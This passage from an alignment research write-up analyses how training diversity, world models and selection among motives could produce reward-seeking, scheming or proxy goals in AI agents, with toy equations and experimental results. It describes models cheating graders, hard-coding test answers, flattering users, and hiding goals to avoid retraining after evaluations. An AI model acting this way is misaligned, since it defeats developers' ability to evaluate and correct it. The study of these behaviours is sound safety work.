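For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the depth n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. At a depth of 1,001, it is at most about 0.02. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one must have an accurate model if it can do so for very deep goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at a depth of 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent need not have learned that the event is possible.

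The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Under either goal, the agent tries an action 100 times. It meets the first goal if a certain result follows at most r times, and the second if the result follows more than r times. If the true probability of the result is 0.3, the best agent will choose "more than r" when r is low and switch to "at most r" when r reaches 30, so the switching point reveals the probability. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of goals.

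The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the rules do not change. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The depth of the goals matters too, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that depends only on the next state even if its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

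An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that are good on average, act partly at random, or see only part of their environment. His proofs treat prediction as betting. If an event has a probability of 0.8, an agent that bets against it with probability w succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is 0.75w. A regret of 3% therefore means it bets the wrong way only 4% of the time. When the agent cannot see everything, it must also remember enough to tell apart histories that call for opposite bets.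 In this case, bets against a series of known odds reveal exact probabilities, but simple bets do not.

What the agent must learn depends on the tasks. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that a single goal requires little information about the environment. If nothing is known about the environment beforehand, an optimal policy for one reward function provides exactly n log m bits of information about it, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to list one action for each state. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

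### Knowing the world and planning with it

These theorems show that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world, but not that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning. In principle, an enormous table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. The compression argument makes such a table unlikely in a network of limited size, but that is a separate argument about training, which the theorems do not cover.

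Neither of the DeepMind results applies directly to the mice in the maze experiments. The 2024 theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's actions change its surroundings. The 2025 theorem requires an agent that accepts many different goals, but the mice were trained on one goal per game. An agent with low regret in every cheese maze must respond correctly to the walls and the cheese, but neither theorem implies that it can find its way to any other square on request.

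### A capacity is not a drive

The main objection to treating these results as evidence of general goal pursuit is that search and world models can serve any goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best policy for any utility function over the model's variables. The cheese-seeker, the reward-seeker and the goal-guarder could all use the same map and route planner. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, x measures how much the agent searches, but no term represents what it searches for.

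The 2025 theorem also assumes that the goal is known. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from an environment and a policy. Their method recovers the environment from a policy and a goal. Because the method requires the goal as an input, the theorem cannot be evidence about which goal an agent has, and an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives need not have a drive to succeed for its own sake.

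*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines an agent as planning towards internally represented goals if it represents possible outcomes, represents which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses both to bring about the outcomes it favours. The world-model theorems concern the first two conditions. The argument about search gives a reason to expect the third, but doesn't indicate which outcomes the agent will favour. Some evidence suggests that networks learn to plan in simple settings, including on problems harder than those in training, but we don't yet know how far existing agents do this.

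But capacities matter even if they are neutral between goals. As the same paper points out, a better model of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse. A mouse that wants to reach the corner but often gets lost will sometimes find the cheese by accident, whereas one that plans well will go straight to the corner.

A better model of the world can even turn an agent's good behaviour bad. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well because of this mistake, so it will stop cleaning if it learns that the dirt still exists.

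The reply applies only to agents that still have a wrong goal, which varied training might have removed. But the variety that makes search worthwhile may not expose a proxy goal. Adding layouts to the original CoinRun, for example, could have greatly increased N without ever moving the coin. More variety of that kind could make an agent better at planning its way to the end of the level without training it to pursue the coin.

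## When breadth favours one motive across all tasks

The arguments about search and world models leave open which goals a capable agent will pursue. Training on many tasks may reinforce a motive that helps in all of them more than a motive that helps in only one. Reward-seeking is the usual example, because an agent that thinks about how it is scored could score higher on almost any task. But the same reasoning could apply to motives that designers want, such as following instructions.

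### Selection among patterns of thought

In the behavioral selection model, which Redwood Research introduced in 2025, training selects among patterns of thought, such as "check what the user asked for" or "work out what the grader will look for". If a pattern tends to produce actions that earn high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens both the pattern and the actions.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the idea with a causal graph of what a pattern's actions in training can lead to. The possible consequences include a high reward and the pattern's continued influence on the model's behaviour in deployment. The hypothesis is that a trained model is more likely to have the patterns whose actions do most to bring about that continued influence.

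The mathematics is simplest if one treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give policy i a weight wᵢ, which is the probability that the model uses it. If the policy earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, then

expected reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises this sum fastest. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually falls to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with the most weight keeps increasing its lead over the others.

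They also built a small language model that behaves this way. It had learned two policies for answering multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. "Alice" answers A questions and refuses B questions, while "Bob" does the opposite. At first the model used each policy about half the time. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels. The model could still answer B questions, but training had selected the policy that refuses them. This shows that training can select among policies in a language model, though the researchers had put both policies there themselves.

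### Motives that fit training equally well

Redwood Research describes three families of motives that could all produce the behaviour that training rewards most:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to do well in training or to influence behaviour in deployment, or they want something closely tied to these, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want the same influence, but only as a means to a long-term goal.
- **Kludges** combine several narrower motives. A coding model might have one habit of writing the expected answers into its program when a test is faulty, and another of telling users what they like to hear.

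Fitness-seekers differ in what they count as success. The reward-seeker in Carlsmith's classification wants a high reward for the current episode. Another kind cares only about the return that follows its current action. These two behave identically when training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models. A third kind wants developers to deploy it and will give up reward if that helps, so it would try to pass the honest tests that expose a reward-seeker. Redwood Research warns that developers who train away visible reward-seeking could end up with this third kind instead.

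These differences matter when circumstances change. If a model exploits faulty tests because it wants reward, a more capable version might look for entirely new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. If the exploit is instead one habit in a kludge that training tuned to familiar tasks, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* considers the model unlikely to competently pursue a strategy unlike anything it had seen.

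### Why one motive might gain from every task

Suppose a model trains equally often on 100 tasks. A habit that helps in only one of them can be reinforced in 1% of the training, while a pattern that helps in all of them can be reinforced on every attempt. For example, asking what the grader will check could help both with a coding problem, where the grader runs tests, and with an essay, where it follows a list of criteria. Redwood Research suggests that this difference, like any general preference for simple solutions, could favour a single goal that applies everywhere over a kludge of narrower ones.

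This requires reinforcement to carry over between tasks. Reinforcing thoughts about the grader in coding tasks has to make the model more likely to think about the grader when it writes essays too. If training instead produces 100 separate habits of thinking about 100 graders, each is reinforced no more than any other habit specific to one task.

Schemers also have one goal for all tasks, but they need extra reasoning to connect success in training to their long-term goal. Redwood Research argues that if the model never uses this reasoning in training, the reasoning might fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. But the concept of reward applies poorly to many situations outside training, so the concept may be less useful to a more powerful system that considers a wider range of actions.

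Some evidence from mazes suggests that variety can also add narrow values rather than replace them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. They tested the agents in mazes containing pairs of objects they had not necessarily seen before. Agents whose training goals had covered more colours and shapes pursued more kinds of objects, and what they learned in the first stage often persisted after the second. This looks more like a growing collection of values than a single motive to score. However, the agents were small networks that saw only images of the maze, and nothing in the experiment encouraged them to reason about reward.

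### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns the argument about breadth into equations. Its model sorts each attempt at a task into one of two types, depending on whether the agent reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. In each environment, three quantities determine the expected reward:

- p, the propensity, is the probability that the agent seeks reward.
- S is its expected reward when it does (the reward-seeking skill).
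- L is its expected reward when it doesn't (the local skill).

The expected reward is therefore

R = pS + (1 − p)L.

If the agent seeks reward in 1% of attempts, always succeeds when it does, and succeeds half the time otherwise, then R = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

The skill gap, S − L, is the agent's skill at seeking reward minus its local skill. When the gap is positive, attempts that involve reward-seeking do better than the rest, so training makes them more common. Training also improves each skill in proportion to how often the agent uses it. An agent that seeks reward in 1% of attempts gets very little practice at it, while its local skill improves in the other 99%. As local skill catches up, reward-seeking loses its advantage. The outcome therefore depends on whether reward-seeking spreads before that happens.

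How quickly each quantity responds to training is its learnability. The equations below are a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, not the author's own notation. They assume that training changes each quantity in the direction that raises R, and they track log-odds, which for p means ln(p/(1 − p)):

rate of change of the log-odds of p = a · p(1 − p)(S − L)

rate of change of the log-odds of S = b · pS(1 − S)

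rate of change of the log-odds of L = c · (1 − p)L(1 − L)

Here a, b and c are the learnabilities. The mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, with two policies, also gives the equation for p, apart from a constant factor. The policies in that model have fixed skills, so it does not support the other two equations.

Reward-seeking can win in a single environment in two ways. It can start with a positive skill gap and spread before the local skill improves much, or it can start without an advantage and gain one because its skill improves quickly. The second way is harder because the reward-seeking skill gets little practice. If both skills start at 0.5 and p is 1%, the reward-seeking skill must be more than 99 times as learnable as the local skill to improve faster at the start.

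Additional environments matter because of transfer. Suppose there are N identical environments, and a fraction T of each change to a propensity or skill in one environment carries over to each of the others. That propensity or skill then changes 1 + (N − 1)T times as fast as it would with one environment. T can differ between the propensity and the two skills. If the reward-seeking skill transfers completely and local skill doesn't transfer at all, 100 environments are enough to give the reward-seeking skill the 99-fold boost required in the example above.

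### The critical diversity

A small case shows what this does to the propensity. Let S = 1 throughout, so the agent always succeeds when it seeks reward. It starts with a local skill of 0.5, and training stops when this reaches 0.9. What matters then is how fast the propensity changes compared with local skill:

K = a[1 + (N − 1)Tₚ] / (c[1 + (N − 1)Tₗ]),

where Tₚ and Tₗ are the transfer of the propensity and of local skill. Dividing the equation for p by the equation for L and integrating gives

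G(p at the end) − G(p at the start) = K[F(0.9) − F(0.5)] ≈ 3.09K,

with G(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − (1 − p)/p and F(L) = ln(L/(1 − L)) − 1/L.

Suppose the two learnabilities a and c are equal, the propensity transfers completely, and local skill doesn't transfer. Then K equals N. An agent that initially seeks reward in 1% of attempts ends up as follows.

| Number of environments | Final propensity to seek reward |
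|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 34 | 82% |
| 40 | nearly 100% |

The change is abrupt because the more often the agent seeks reward, the more often training can reinforce reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments for which the final propensity for reward-seeking exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the critical diversity here is 34 environments.

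The rarer a motive is at the start, the more environments it takes for training to favour it. In this example, the critical diversity is 4 if the agent starts by seeking reward in 10% of attempts, and 326 if it starts at 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in the starting propensity requires about ten times as many environments. This agrees with the main result of *Physics of RL*, that the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If the argument is right, a low initial rate of reward-seeking gives little reassurance to developers who keep adding environments.

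The numbers depend on assumptions such as when training stops, so they are not predictions. If training continued until local skill reached 0.99, the critical diversity for an agent starting at 1% would fall from 34 to 19.

The author also simulated up to 10,000 environments that differ in starting skill and learnability, with more transfer between similar environments. Reward-seeking again increased with diversity, assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. The author adjusted the distances between environments to keep the critical diversity in a convenient range, so only its trend is informative.

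### When more environments do not help

In this model, diversity favours reward-seeking only if the agent already seeks reward at least occasionally, because training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs. Reward-seeking must also start with a skill advantage or gain one before local skill catches up, and it must transfer well enough compared with local skill. If the agent still has to get better at seeking reward, both that skill and its tendency to seek reward must transfer.

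"Well enough" depends on the starting point. The next table uses the same case, with a starting propensity of 1%, but varies how well each quantity transfers. In the last row, the propensity is also 50 times as learnable as local skill.

| Transfer of propensity | Transfer of local skill | 1 environment | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
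| 50% | 5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 60%, with the faster propensity | nearly 100% | 20% | 3.0% | 2.1% |

When the propensity and local skill transfer equally well, the number of environments has no effect. In the third row, the propensity transfers ten times as well as local skill, but reward-seeking still never takes over. K would have to exceed 33 for that to happen, and it cannot rise above the ratio of the two transfers, which is 10, however many environments there are. Better transfer therefore guarantees some increase in this case, but not a large one.

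In the last row, the agent becomes a reward-seeker when it trains in one environment but not when it trains in ten. This could happen if many tasks need the same skills but have very different graders. Learning to do one task well would then help the agent with the others, but thinking about one task's grader would not.

A skill disadvantage can have a similar effect. If reward-seeking succeeds in 30% of attempts and local skill in 50%, and the reward-seeking skill improves too slowly to catch up, training reduces the propensity to seek reward. Because this propensity transfers, the reduction spreads to every environment, so adding environments makes reward-seeking disappear sooner.

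### Doubts about the model

*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. Attempts do not divide cleanly into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't, a single number may not capture how much an agent seeks reward, and the effects of different environments may not simply add up. Its model also assumes training on all environments at once, although the paper reports that a curriculum of increasingly difficult environments seemed to give similar results.

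Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the two skills are separate. An agent that works out what a grader rewards still has to write the program, so practice at programming should improve its results whether or not it thinks about the grader. The author expects that including this overlap would make reward-seeking easier to reach, because practice without reward-seeking would also improve the reward-seeking skill.

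One reader pointed out that the model has no penalty for learning or using a skill. It leaves out penalties for long reasoning, for example. A penalty could favour reward-seeking if one general skill replaced many local ones, since the agent would get the same performance with a smaller total penalty. But if reward-seeking depends on the local skill in every environment anyway, it adds to the penalty, and training might do better to improve the local skill further. The effect therefore depends on how much local skill a reward-seeker still needs.

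The same reader concluded that reward-seeking can't be defined as whatever carries over between environments. Arithmetic carries over very well, but it isn't a motive. Similarly, only the variable names in the model's equations refer to reward-seeking. If p were relabelled as the propensity to check one's arithmetic, the critical diversity would be the same. The model may therefore explain why general skills and habits spread, but finding out whether reward-seeking is among them requires measuring its skill gap and its transfer in real systems.

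Another exchange concerned the claim in *Physics of RL* that reward-seeking is necessary for deceptive alignment. A commenter imagined an AI that should promote dumbbells but learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It might behave well in training because that leads to many such dumbbells, without thinking about reward. A reply called this ordinary misgeneralization, which could go unnoticed but would not resist attempts to detect it. On this view, an agent that wants to protect its goal from training has to reason about how training would change it. But the reply conceded that an AI might hide its goal because it expects developers to withdraw or retrain it after a bad safety evaluation, and that this may not require reasoning about the reward process. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define deceptive alignment, but it matters in practice because a test for reasoning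 about reward could miss an agent that reasons only about evaluations.

Reward-seeking in the model's sense isn't necessarily harmful. The author notes that a reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation by asking what a good grader would reward there, but it could also behave very badly, for example if it sought reward only to protect another goal. The model predicts how often an agent reasons about reward, not what the agent will do with that reasoning after training.

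No one has yet fitted the model to real training runs. In a proposed first test, researchers would create a skill gap in language models, then measure how reward-seeking spreads in one environment and in several. If the model is right, reward-seeking should be able to take over from a weaker initial tendency when there are more environments.

### Intended motives can spread too

Following instructions is also useful in many environments. If p instead stands for the propensity to ask what the user wants and then do it, a positive skill gap and good transfer would let this motive spread in the same way. It may also start out more common, because developers usually train language models to follow instructions before most of the reinforcement learning. In the worked case, if an agent started with this motive in 10% of attempts, the motive would need only 4 environments to take over.

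That case has only one general motive. The head start matters differently when following instructions and seeking reward are both present and earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains that training changes a pattern in proportion to both how much better than average it does and how often the model uses it. Two patterns with equal reward have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the larger boost.

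Suppose a model follows its instructions for their own sake in 10% of attempts and seeks reward in 5%, and both always succeed. In the other 85%, it does something that always fails. Under the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues, by the time failures have fallen to about 6%, instruction-following accounts for 85% of attempts and reward-seeking for 9%, so a lead of two to one has grown to more than nine to one. If the starting shares were reversed, reward-seeking would gain the same lead, and the model's success rate in training would be the same.

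This calculation follows the average course of training. Real training uses a limited number of attempts at each step, so chance also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations, motives that started equal often ended far apart because one happened to occur more often early on.

The intended motive's head start is less likely to last if it earns less reward than a competing motive. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds in 80% of tasks, while cheating the grader always succeeds. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. More diverse training could make this switch less likely by adding well-graded tasks, which reduce the average benefit of cheating, or more likely by adding graders that the model can fool. Under the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues, any remaining advantage to cheating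 eventually leads the model to cheat, though a smaller advantage takes longer.

Developers can try to remove this advantage without fixing every grader. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions ask for the exploit that the grader would reward. A model that exploits the grader is then also following its instructions, so training no longer favours reward-seeking over instruction-following. Redwood Research says that such methods can help aligned motives fit training almost as well as possible. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that training constrains motives less than it constrains actions, so a model might keep good motives even in environments that reward bad behaviour.

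An agent's earlier motives may also limit how strongly it learns later ones. Brown and Young found that when an agent's second goal shared a feature with its first, the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had learned to pursue red crosses and then trained on red rings could succeed largely by continuing to pursue red things. By analogy, a model that already earns its reward by following instructions may have little reason to learn to think about reward. But if a model first learned to seek a high score, that motive would limit its learning of better ones in the same way.

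There is some direct evidence that desirable traits spread across tasks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI on an otherwise ordinary mix of reinforcement learning data, plus a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations, it did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on evaluations unrelated to health.

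These results weaken the assumption that only reward-seeking can benefit from transfer. But they measure behaviour, and a reward-seeker that had learned what graders tend to approve of might also have scored better. The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, while helpful prompts still improved its answers about as much as before. This is consistent with a lasting change in its dispositions, but the model may value honesty or may have learned that honest answers score well.

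## How varying the levels differs from varying the tasks

Diverse training strengthens a motive that helps in every environment only if competing motives help in fewer of them. In the maze experiments on proxy goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the layouts but kept one goal per game, so wanting cheese helped in every cheese maze. The claim that diversity removes proxy goals may therefore be about varied levels, and the claim that it strengthens general goal pursuit about varied tasks.

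### One goal or many

Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes, and reaching the cheese earns reward in all of them. Wanting cheese and wanting reward both work in every maze, so another 1,000 mazes of the same kind would reinforce both motives equally. If the cheese moves around, a mouse that wants to reach a particular corner loses reward, but a mouse that wants cheese still does as well as one that wants reward.

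Now suppose a sign in each maze names one of 20 objects, and only that object earns reward. Wanting cheese, or any other single object, helps in one episode out of 20 and usually wastes time in the others. Two general motives still work in every episode: going to whatever the sign names, and scoring well. They lead to different behaviour only when the rewarded object isn't the one on the sign, for example because a programming error rewards the key when the sign names the cheese.

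The table applies this argument to four training set-ups. "Varied levels" means that the positions of the objects vary. Having many layouts is not enough on its own, as CoinRun showed.

| Set-up | Proxies that can survive | General motives that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar levels, one task: the cheese is always in the corner | Going to the corner, or repeating a memorized route | Following the sign and seeking reward both fit, with no advantage over wanting cheese or the corner |
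| Varied levels, one task: the cheese can be anywhere | Wanting something that always accompanies cheese, such as its colour | Both fit, with no advantage over wanting cheese |
| Similar levels, many tasks: each object has its own fixed place | Going to the place associated with each word on the sign | Both fit, and both beat wanting any single object |
| Varied levels, many tasks: any object can be anywhere | Habits that help with most tasks, or a separate want for each word | Both fit, and both may gain if reinforcement carries over between tasks |

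The third row shows that varying the tasks does not replace varying the levels. A mouse could learn to go to the top left for "cheese" and the bottom right for "key" without recognizing either object. The second row shows that varying the levels can remove the corner goal without favouring a general motive.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training can produce run-time search depends on how many situations need different behaviour, regardless of whether the layouts or the goals vary. Varied levels could therefore produce a better planner that still pursues only cheese, while varied tasks could strengthen both planning and a general motive.

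If the sign and the score always agree in training, adding more tasks does not determine which one the agent will follow. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) supports this with a lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

### Weak points in the argument

Even when varied tasks rule out a single narrow want, the agent could still learn a kludge made of separate rules for different tasks. A mouse could learn 20 such rules, such as "if the sign names the cheese, want cheese". A kludge becomes less plausible as the number of tasks grows, especially if the agent must handle tasks it has never seen, but no known number of tasks rules it out.

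Some concrete things also stay useful when the tasks change. If most of the 20 objects are behind locked doors, collecting keys helps with most tasks, and the mouse may come to value keys for their own sake. Varying the tasks might even strengthen this proxy, because collecting keys would lead to reward in more situations. Removing the proxy would require levels in which collecting keys wastes time, as in Keys and Chests.

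The argument also compares motives, whereas the toy model in *Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking with local skill. Local skill may not transfer between levels even when the goal stays the same. If each maze needs its own tricks, 1,000 mazes could act like 1,000 separate environments in that model, and varied levels alone could reach the critical diversity. But a general habit of planning a route to the cheese would transfer just as well as one of planning for reward, so planning may spread in this case whether it aims at the cheese or at reward.

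Finally, goals that get equal exposure in training may not be reinforced equally. If some cheese mazes have an exploitable fault in their scoring, reward-seeking scores higher than cheese-seeking even though there is only one task. Conversely, an agent with no information about how its score works can't reason about it, however many tasks it trains on.

### What agents learned from one or two goals

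Brown and Young tested how an agent's preferences depend on which objects it was trained to reach. Each maze measured 8 by 8 squares and contained a single goal object, such as a red cross. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which made 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of every agent, each on a different second goal. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

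They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had a colour or a shape that no agent had trained on. Training had never rewarded these agents for choosing between two objects, so they could have behaved erratically. Instead, one score per object was enough to describe most of their choices. The researchers used the Elo system, best known for ranking chess players. Leaving aside episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the probability that it reaches A before B is

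P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

where V_A and V_B are the two scores. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

For each agent, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure comes from a larger group of 297 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze.

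Agents usually generalized by shape more than by colour. Brown and Young explain why early preferences persist with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a target. The table gives a simplified example with a target of 4, in which all features are equally easy to learn.

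| Training | Red | Cross | Black | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At the start of its second stage, the agent in the second row already values a red ring at 2 because it is red. The ring's value needs to rise by only 2 more points, which red and ring share equally. In both two-stage examples, the agent still values crosses because training on rings does not lower their value.

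In the full version of the model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. This version predicted preferences much better than one that ignored the first stage of training, but only slightly better than one that used both stages and ignored their order. Order therefore explained little of the overall variation, though it did matter when the two goals shared a feature.

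The simplified example also suggests why agents trained on more distinct features pursued more objects. The agent trained on a red cross and a black ring would value a red ring or a black cross at 4, the same as its training goals. This link between features and objects pursued is the study's clearest result about breadth, but longer training may explain part of it. All 88 agents trained on three or four features had two stages of training, while 12 of the 20 trained on two features had only one.

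The results don't show what happens when an agent trains on many goals together. Each of the 108 agents trained on at most two goals, one after the other, and the old goal object was absent in the second stage unless the two goals were the same. The second stage therefore had no levels that distinguished wanting the old object from wanting only the new one, and an agent that still wanted the old object lost no reward. If both objects had been present, an agent that went to the wrong one would have lost reward. Brown and Young's model predicts that training then lowers the value of the wrong object's features.

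The mazes also had no signs or anything similar to give instructions, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would learn to follow them. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one type of network, though the many combinations of goals partly make up for this.

### Designing the task and the level together

Agents that receive a different task in each episode are more like the mouse with the sign. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) extended unsupervised environment design to such agents. As far as they know, earlier work in the field had generated levels only for a fixed task.

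The ATLAS method selects pairs of a task and a level. A level is a set of rooms with doors, keys, balls and squares in various colours. A task is a sequence of one to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". A reward machine, a small program that tracks progress through the steps, gives the agent 1 point when the agent finishes the task. The agent receives the reward machine as an input, along with a view of the area in front of it.

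ATLAS uses prioritized level replay or ACCEL to keep level-task pairs with high estimated regret. ACCEL can also edit the level, for example by moving an object, or the task, for example by adding a step. Agents did significantly worse when the researchers disabled either kind of edit.

When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. A task might require a red door in a level without doors. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing, while the regret-based methods collected mostly solvable pairs and did far better. In another experiment, the researchers built each task only from objects present in its level, which made 83.4% of pairs solvable. Domain randomization then matched the regret-based methods, at about 92% on a set of hand-designed problems, while the regret-based methods improved by only 1 to 3%.

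Regret therefore helped in these experiments mainly by filtering out impossible pairs, whereas in the grid worlds it helped by finding levels that exposed a proxy goal.

One of the hand-designed problems could in principle reveal a proxy goal. The agent has to face a square, but unlocking a certain blue door makes the problem unsolvable. An agent that had learned to value opening doors, because this helps with so many tasks, would fail. An agent that planned badly would also fail, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report only how often agents solved the problems. Domain randomization did much worse on this problem, as it did on everything else in the first experiment, so the comparison provides little evidence about goals.

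ATLAS also could not distinguish an agent that follows instructions from one that seeks reward. The same reward machine gives the agent its task and determines its score, so the two always match. Language models usually get a written request, while separate tests or a grader determine the reward. The reward can then favor something other than what was requested, and each new task adds another chance of this.

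### What developers vary for language-model agents

Work on language-model agents uses several words for variety, and they do not line up with the distinction between levels and tasks. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three practices:

- Trajectory scaling collects more or better attempts at largely the same tasks.
- Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions while the rules of the environment stay fixed.
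- Environment scaling changes the rules themselves, such as the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it receives.

Zhang and colleagues classify *Beyond Fixed Tasks* as task scaling. Moving the cheese would also count, because it changes the starting conditions, and so would changing the goal from cheese to keys. Readers who know only that an agent was trained on more tasks therefore can't tell which row of the earlier table applies. They also need to know whether the extra tasks changed what earned reward or only where to find it.

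Environment scaling could affect both proxy goals and general goal pursuit. New rules can break habits that depended on the old ones. If the feedback also changes, an agent can no longer rely on knowing one particular grader, but a general habit of working out how each grader behaves could still help. Doing what each task specifies could help just as much if the graders reward it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need varied environments to learn to adapt to new rules, but they do not measure agents' goals. They propose training agents to maximize average performance over environments. This has the same weakness as domain randomization unless designers deliberately make the environments that reveal proxy goals common.

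Researchers mostly add variety to improve capability. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes diversity as a way to stop agents from overfitting to particular action patterns. It cites a view that simple tasks in complex environments may teach agents more than complex tasks in simple ones, and warns of diminishing returns from just adding more environments. However, an agent's motives may keep changing after its performance levels off. In the toy model of reward-seeking, a few extra environments could change the outcome abruptly.

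A fourth practice varies the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools, instructions and memory. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and environment the same but created three versions of each of five harness components, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different components appeared equally often. One version gave the tools meaningless names and added others that did nothing.

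On one benchmark, training the larger of two models on the 18 harnesses instead of one raised its success rate on unseen combinations from 48.1% to 58.6%. Its success rate in the original harness fell only from 59.8% to 59.6%. The smaller model did better when trained on the 18 harnesses than on all 243 with the same amount of training, even though the larger set included the test combinations. A random set of 18 did worse than the balanced one.

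Varying the harness is a form of level diversity, because the agent's circumstances change while its goal stays the same. It could remove a habit tied to a tool's name, much as moving the coin removes a habit of running to the right. By the argument above, it should not favor reward-seeking over doing the task, assuming the score rewards the task correctly in every harness. Bai and colleagues measured success rates and skills such as error recovery, so they did not test this.

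### What an adversary could add when tasks vary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee could in principle extend to varied tasks by treating each combination of task and layout as one level, with the true goal being to do what the task specifies. The agent would have to see both the task and the layout, and the guarantee's other assumptions would have to hold.

A proxy goal may survive training if only rare combinations of level and task expose it. Suppose a mouse recognizes 19 of the 20 objects by sight but finds the bell by going to its usual place. If the sign names the bell in 1 episode out of 20, and the bell has moved in 1 maze out of 100, only 1 training episode in 2,000 exposes the mistake. An adversary could pair that sign with such mazes much more often.

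An adversary might also speed up the selection of general motives. As it finds the pairs where narrow motives fail, those motives earn less reward, while a motive that works for every pair keeps its full reward. But regret would still not favour following the sign over scoring well, just as it did not favour the cheese-seeker over the reward-seeker.

Varying the tasks may also make regret harder to estimate. Mead and colleagues found that the usual estimates get worse at identifying challenging levels as environments grow, and adding tasks multiplies the number of level-task pairs the adversary has to search. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that any method of scoring these pairs may get stuck on some where the agent cannot improve.

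*SPADE* (2026) describes a version of this training for language models. One model designs environments and writes a short hint for each, and its reward depends on how much the hint helps a second model succeed. Regret is high when the second model can solve the problem with the hint but not without it. If it fails either way, regret is low and the method treats the environment as intractable.

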